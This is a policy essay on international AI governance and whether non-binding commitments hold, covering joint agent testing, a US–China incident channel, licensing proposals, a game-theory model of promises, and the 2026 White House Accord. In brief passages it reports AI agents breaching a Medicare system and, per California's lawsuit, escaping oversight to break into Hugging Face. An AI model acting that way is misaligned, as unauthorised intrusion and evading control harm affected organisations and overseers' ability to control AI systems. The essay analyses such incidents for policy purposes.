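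It has also published three joint tests. The third, in July 2025, covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking by AI agents. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) records that Australia took part. This was 11 months before the Medicare breach, but the exercise could not have warned Australia about OpenAI's agent. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) states that the main purpose was to improve testing methods. In the strand on fraud and leaks, the agents used simulated tools, and the report identifies the models only as A, B, C and D. A government could learn from this how to design a better test, but could not use the results to decide whether to allow a product.

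Taking part in such tests does not necessarily teach a country to run them alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each member's role in all three exercises and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. Neither Kenya nor Canada had a documented role in running models in any exercise, though the records do not show whether that was their choice.

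This division of work also affects the quality of the results. In the third exercise, AI models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and the models' judgements were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kiswahili speakers in Kenya could spot such mistakes but did not control the scoring system. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant have direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work and have the right to publish.

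The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise. Smaller groups can still run joint tests without the United States. Singapore and South Korea, for example, tested whether agents could complete routine office tasks without leaking data, according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

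The network cannot make a developer hand over a model, report an incident or delay a release. It could still help with incidents by keeping an emergency contact for each member and agreeing on a standard report form. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, so a single report sent to every affected country would save the company and the governments time.

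### The US–China channel

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American statement uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, where the Chinese one uses "AI". Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

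US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

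The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. AsiaOne did not mention a separate session of the dialogue or a date for opening the channel. The promised exchange may have been the leaders' own conversation.

A channel for governments to notify each other of AI incidents is useful only if each government learns about incidents in time to report them. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy analyst Paul Triolo said both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents domestically, then agree on when to notify each other. The United States has no national reporting requirement of this kind, so the federal government may know only what developers volunteer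 or states pass on.

The two governments also need to decide how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Triolo thought an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like Medicare's would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. A lower threshold would give earlier warning, but it would require each country to admit more failures to its main rival.

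The channel between China and the United States does not include other countries. Under the arrangement announced in September, neither government would have to tell Australia if a Chinese AI agent broke into an Australian hospital's systems.

### An international standard-setter or licensing body

Some proposals would give an international body more authority than the network has. In 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an authority for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It would inspect and audit projects above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could restrict their deployment.

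*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organisation that would set standards and certify countries that regulate their developers well enough. National regulators would continue to license the companies. Members would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries and could also stop selling them advanced chips.

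Civil aviation already works partly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits how well countries supervise airlines, but national authorities issue the licences. Countries generally have to recognise each other's licences if these meet the minimum standards, and they can restrict flights from a country whose supervision is poor.

The sovereignty objection is that powerful countries will not let foreigners overrule them on a technology they consider vital to their security. Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership. Trager's design partly answers this objection by leaving licensing to national governments, but it would work only if enough large markets enforced its import ban. If the United States refused to join, the other members would have to give up American AI products or abandon the ban.

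Verification is harder for AI than for nuclear material. Inspectors can measure uranium, but model weights can be copied, and the same chips can train a permitted model or a forbidden one. As a partial solution, Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the weights they are training. Inspectors would later check whether the developer's account of the training run explained those snapshots. Inspectors would also need to track who owned large numbers of advanced chips.

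That method could help enforce a limit on large training runs. It would not have caught the Medicare breach, which came from an agent's actions, and would not stop people from misusing a model they had already downloaded. Inspectors would also need consent to enter. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty a few weeks later.

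A body that only sets standards is much easier to create than one that issues licenses, because its members can agree on test methods and incident reports without showing each other their most valuable models. Small countries could also copy its standards into national law. A licensing body would need the United States and China to accept outside inspections, and in late 2026 they were still working out how to notify each other of accidents.

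Kenya's experience in the joint tests suggests that host countries should ask for access to the models and a share of the work of running the tests, as well as a vote in a standard-setting body. Otherwise, the countries that already have the models and the best laboratories will decide what counts as evidence.

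## Judging whether a non-binding commitment will hold

No court would enforce most of these cross-border arrangements, and the same is true of many promises that developers make at home. Some non-binding promises change what companies do for years, while others disappear as soon as they threaten a launch date. Five questions help to judge a promise before anyone relies on it:

- Is it specific enough that two people would agree on whether the company had kept it?
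- Can outsiders observe a breach?
- Who may change it, and how much warning must they give?
- What does a breach cost?
- What does keeping it cost when rivals do not?

A promise can be specific and still be impossible for outsiders to check. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then on research into controlling AI systems smarter than people, but only OpenAI could see how it divided that computing power. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the research team never received that share. OpenAI broke up the team the same month.

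The Sewel convention had the opposite problem, because everyone could see what Westminster did but the word "normally" left room to deny a breach.

Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept a commitment when the terms are unpublished, as with the White House's August framework.

### When keeping a promise pays

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, helps with the last two questions. Suppose two rival developers promise each other to finish certain safety tests before every release. Each developer's yearly profit depends on what both of them do:

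- *T* is the profit from breaking the promise while the rival keeps it.
- *R* is the profit when both keep it.
- *P* is the profit after the promise has collapsed and both skip the tests.

*T* is the largest of the three and *P* the smallest. Each developer also gives next year's profit a weight *δ*, between 0 and 1, compared with this year's. At a weight of 0.8, a profit of $10 million next year counts as $8 million today. Suppose that after one breach, the promise collapses from the following year and never recovers. The condition for keeping it then takes four steps to derive:

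1. Keeping the promise forever is worth *R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R* / (1 − *δ*).
2. Breaking it now brings *T* this year and *P* in every later year, which adds up to *T* + *δP* / (1 − *δ*).
3. Keeping it pays if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *δ*) gives *R* ≥ (1 − *δ*)*T* + *δP*.
4. Solving for *δ* gives the condition:

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

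With profits of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. A developer keeps the promise if it values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's.

An expected one-off penalty of 1 for a breach, such as a one-in-five chance of losing 5, lowers *T* from 5 to 4, and the condition becomes (4 − 3) / (4 − 1), or one third. The penalty is only half the immediate gain of 2 from cheating, but it still helps because the developer also expects to lose the benefits of cooperation.

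Slow detection has the opposite effect. If the rival takes *k* years to notice a breach, the cheat collects *T* in each of those years, and *δᵏ* replaces *δ* in the condition. A developer with a weight of 0.8 would keep the promise if its rival would notice a breach within three years (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), but would break it if detection took four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

### Why a short race weakens promises

The weight a developer gives to future profit also depends on how likely the competition is to continue. Suppose a developer would normally value next year's profit at 0.9 of this year's, but sees a 50 percent chance that one company will win a permanent lead before then. The weight falls to 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, which is too low for the promise in the example to hold.

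A decisive lead would also make cheating more profitable. If *T* rises from 5 to 9, the required weight rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Developers who expect AI to automate AI research within a few years therefore have two commercial reasons to break a promise they might have kept in a slower industry.

If both developers know which release will be the last that matters, the promise can fail completely. Neither has a commercial reason to keep it for that release, since no later cooperation depends on it. Both can foresee this, so they have no commercial reason to keep it for the release before that either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier release, back to the current one.

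The calculation assumes two equal companies that can recognise a breach, but real developers may cut a test short and disagree about whether that counts as one. It leaves out the public, who may suffer far more from a breach than either company, and the possibility that employees and founders will keep a promise because they believe in it. Even when the condition holds, both companies may break the promise if each expects the other to do so.

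The condition also does not apply to a promise that only one company makes. If keeping the promise earns the company less every year than breaking it would, and its rivals will never reciprocate, caring more about future profit will not make the company keep it.

### The 2023 White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of whether AI companies keep voluntary commitments. It covers eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. The commitments included safety testing, protecting model weights and sharing information with governments.

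The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on every indicator, using material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two people independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Membership may not explain the gap, because the six were also among the richest companies and the most experienced at building frontier models.

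A low score does not prove a breach, because the researchers gave a zero whenever they found too little public evidence, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. This matters most for the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and some may have withheld details to avoid helping thieves. The average score for that commitment is 17 percent in the paper's abstract but 22.9 percent in its results. The company scores described in the paper fit the lower figure.

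Companies visibly kept several of the promises. All 16 reported what their main models could do. The eight that made audio or visual models scored 84 percent on measures to identify AI-generated content. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the 2024 agreements that gave the US government access to their models, and were the only companies to get credit for sharing information with government.

Differences in cost could explain this pattern. Wang and colleagues noticed that a company that describes what its model can do is also advertising it. Better protection for weights, by contrast, costs money, and few customers would see it. The scores cannot show how much the companies would have done without the commitments. To make that clearer in future, the researchers recommended that signatories publish a report after six months on what they had done to meet each commitment.

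### The 2024 Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments* lists the signatories, including Zhipu AI in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Each framework would explain how the company measured severe risks and when it would consider them intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

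METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Ten of them were among the original 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, and the other seven published theirs after promising to do so. Several did so within days of the deadline, which suggests that having a deadline helped.

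xAI's contribution in February 2025 was only a draft, and it applied to future models. The company planned to release a revised version within three months but took about six. A strict reader would count that as a breach, while a lenient one would count the draft as compliance. The commitments did not specify how complete a framework had to be.

Publishing a document is also easier than holding back a model, which is the other half of the commitment. The companies set the thresholds that would require them to hold a model back, so a developer under pressure can raise its threshold and still claim to have kept its word.

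### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, began in 2023 with a promise to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards the policy required. But shortly beforehand, it had revised the policy's security requirements to exclude some threats from insiders.

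Anthropic's revised safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause development regardless of what rivals did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead committed to publish goals for improving its safeguards and regular reports on its models' risks.

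One reason Anthropic gave was that its tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had also done less than the company had hoped for in 2023, and it thought one developer might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would determine how fast AI development proceeded.

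The last reason is that one company's promise doesn't bind its rivals. OpenAI's April 2025 framework already let the company relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Both companies can reasonably argue that a promise that can't be kept helps nobody. But people may have joined Anthropic, invested in it or opposed regulation partly because of the old pledge, and the company could drop it without their agreement.

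A better promise would have included the exception from the start. Anthropic could have specified what evidence of a rival's progress would release it from the pause, and had an outside body confirm that evidence. A 90-day notice period would also have given regulators time to respond before a weaker rule took effect.

### What happened in the chemical industry

American chemical manufacturers adopted the Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members of the industry's main trade association had to follow the programme's codes on matters such as pollution and safe transport. In its early years, the programme did not require outside certification or set explicit penalties.

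Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the chemical industry's voluntary Responsible Care program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used federal records of toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Emissions fell across the industry, but members of the program improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that were dirtier than their peers were also more likely to join.

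Companies chose whether to join the programme, and it may also have helped non-members by spreading better methods, which would hide some of its benefit. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for companies' choice to join. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

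Together, the two studies are good evidence that membership of a voluntary programme is a poor indicator of performance when nobody checks it. The trade association later made outside certification compulsory. Regulators could measure chemical emissions every year but have no comparable figure for the risk of an AI catastrophe, so a weak AI programme could go unnoticed for longer.

### The White House Accord

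President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company committed to four layers of control, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop it from hacking other systems.
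2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. The National Law Review found no penalties, no supervising agency and no rules on auditors' qualifications or methods. The companies do not have to publish the audits. They also choose and pay their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest.

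The September text contained no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards would follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The table applies the five questions to the Accord before and after the December meeting.

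| Question | As signed in September | After the December meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Is it specific? | Four layers, but no definition of "robust" controls | Dates for each layer, with the minimum standards still unwritten |
| Can outsiders observe a breach? | Hardly, because nobody has to publish the audits | They can see whether each company announces a process by 31 December |
| Who may change it? | The text sets no procedure | No procedure announced |
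| What does a breach cost? | Bad publicity and the administration's displeasure | The same |
| What does keeping it cost if rivals do not? | Little for staff and audits, but a lot if a finding delays a model | The same |

The signatories will probably meet the December deadlines, because hiring a team and an auditor costs them little. A harder case would arise if an auditor found a serious fault in a model a week before its launch. The Accord commits the company to fix the fault but does not require it to delay the launch while it does so.

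Several competitors are outside the agreement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere joined a newer pledge, November's "Paris call", in which companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

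The Accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to write standards, and closer cooperation carries antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) noted that plaintiffs had already filed antitrust suits over developers' alleged coordination to slow AI. A promise among rivals to delay dangerous models would look more like a cartel than a promise to hire auditors would, although it would also be more useful.

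### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It reports to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Clayton chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

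The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the first decisions. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross would run a working group on the Accord, while Michael would build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force also agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. It did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

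The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They announced no penalty, but companies may still take the warning seriously, as OpenAI did with the government's request to limit GPT-5.6. However, such informal pressure may depend more on a company's relations with the White House than on its conduct.

The December and January deadlines fall before the 120 days end, so the Force could publish a list showing which companies had hired an auditor, whom they had chosen, and whether each company's board committee had met. This would cost almost nothing and would make several possible breaches visible.

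OpenAI has the clearest public record of compliance so far. In November it linked its agreements with four outside evaluators to the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The evaluators' projects mostly concern alignment and monitoring, so the work does not appear to cover the biological and chemical controls that the third layer also includes. Before the signing, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to admit outside evaluators, so it is hard to credit the Accord with their doing so. The December deadline for hiring auditors suggests that at least some signatories did not yet have an auditor that met the Accord's terms.

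### Turning a promise into a legal risk

A public promise can have legal consequences even when nobody can sue to enforce it. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If a developer advertised that an independent auditor checked its controls but had no auditor, the FTC would have a fairly simple case.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that this possibility gives the government enough power to punish companies that break the Accord. That seems too optimistic, because the FTC would find it much harder to prove that controls were not "robust", and a broken promise does not by itself prove that the company meant to mislead anyone when making it.

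A company's first deception case usually ends in an order, and large fines come only if the company breaks that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 over claims that it had violated a 2012 privacy order. A penalty that arrives seven years later, and only after a second offence, would do little to lower *T* in the earlier equation. Ferguson, an official responsible for enforcing deception law, also helps to lead the Force, whose stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI.

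States can bring similar claims. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) explained that the state relies on its law against unfair and fraudulent business practices and on public nuisance law.

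California has sued to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged conduct. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company had found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the allegations by early December.

The size of any penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each one. If a court counted 80 incidents, the maximum would be $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it counted a misleading statement to each of a million customers as a separate violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

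A company that promises nothing has less to fear from deception law, so its lawyers may replace a clear commitment with a statement of aspirations. Lawmakers can prevent this by requiring companies to publish certain facts, as California does with safety frameworks. For the Accord, the most useful facts would be the auditor's name, the scope of the audit, and the number of serious findings the company had not fixed.

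### Contracts and default rules

A contract can make a promise enforceable if each side gives something in return. A hospital group could require the developer to keep an outside auditor and report any weakening of its safeguards as a condition of purchase, and could reserve the right to leave and recover its fees after a breach. Government buyers could do the same on a larger scale. But these clauses mostly protect customers, who may not care about dangers to other people.

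A deposit would protect outsiders better. The developer would place money with a third party and lose it if an agreed evaluator found a breach. In the earlier example, an expected penalty of 1 lowered the required weight to one third. A deposit of 10 would produce that penalty if evaluators caught 10 percent of breaches. If better access let them catch half, a deposit of 2 would be enough.

Default rules decide what happens when the parties fail to agree or an official misses a deadline. OpenAI's June blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but developers could release a model anyway if CAISI did not finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the strength of this requirement would depend on CAISI's capacity. CAISI is small enough that it might often miss the deadline, and a developer would have little reason to help it finish.

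Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described a useful alternative, the "penalty default," in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). It is a rule that the better-informed party dislikes, so that party has a reason to reveal information and negotiate something better. For government testing, the default could depend on who delayed the tests. If the developer provided working access late, the release would wait for the tests. If the developer provided access on time but the agency was late, the developer could release the model to a limited group of customers while the tests continued.

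The same method would suit the Accord's minimum standards. Congress could pass a law applying CAISI's draft to all the companies if they had not published adequate standards by a fixed date. The companies could still write better rules than the agency's, but failing to agree would no longer let them avoid rules.

### How voluntary norms can lead to law

There is a good case for starting with voluntary commitments, because they let companies and officials learn which checks work before a legislature makes them compulsory. California's rules on safety frameworks developed this way. The 2023 White House commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues, and the Accord's signatories agreed that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

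Voluntary commitments can also create support for legislation. A developer that already pays for audits has a reason to support a law requiring them, because its competitors would then have to pay too. Crowell & Moring found that the FRONTIER Act contains many of the Accord's principles, so Congress could use the first year's audits to decide how much access auditors need and what their reports should cover.

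The danger is that a non-binding commitment will take the place of legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Legislators who share Sacks's view may see no need to legislate.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) compared toxic emissions across American states. It found that companies reduced emissions more in states where conservation groups had more members, which it used as a sign of a greater threat of regulation. A credible threat of regulation can therefore improve voluntary conduct. But the companies may have reduced emissions to avoid stricter rules, and their incentive would weaken if the threat disappeared.

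A legislature can keep the threat credible by scheduling a vote when the promise begins and asking for the evidence it will need. For the Accord, a committee could request the audit reports in confidence by the summer of 2027 and prepare a bill that takes effect if companies refuse. The bill's drafters would still have to define its terms. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, four years after Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyber incidents, federal officials had not settled which incidents they must report.
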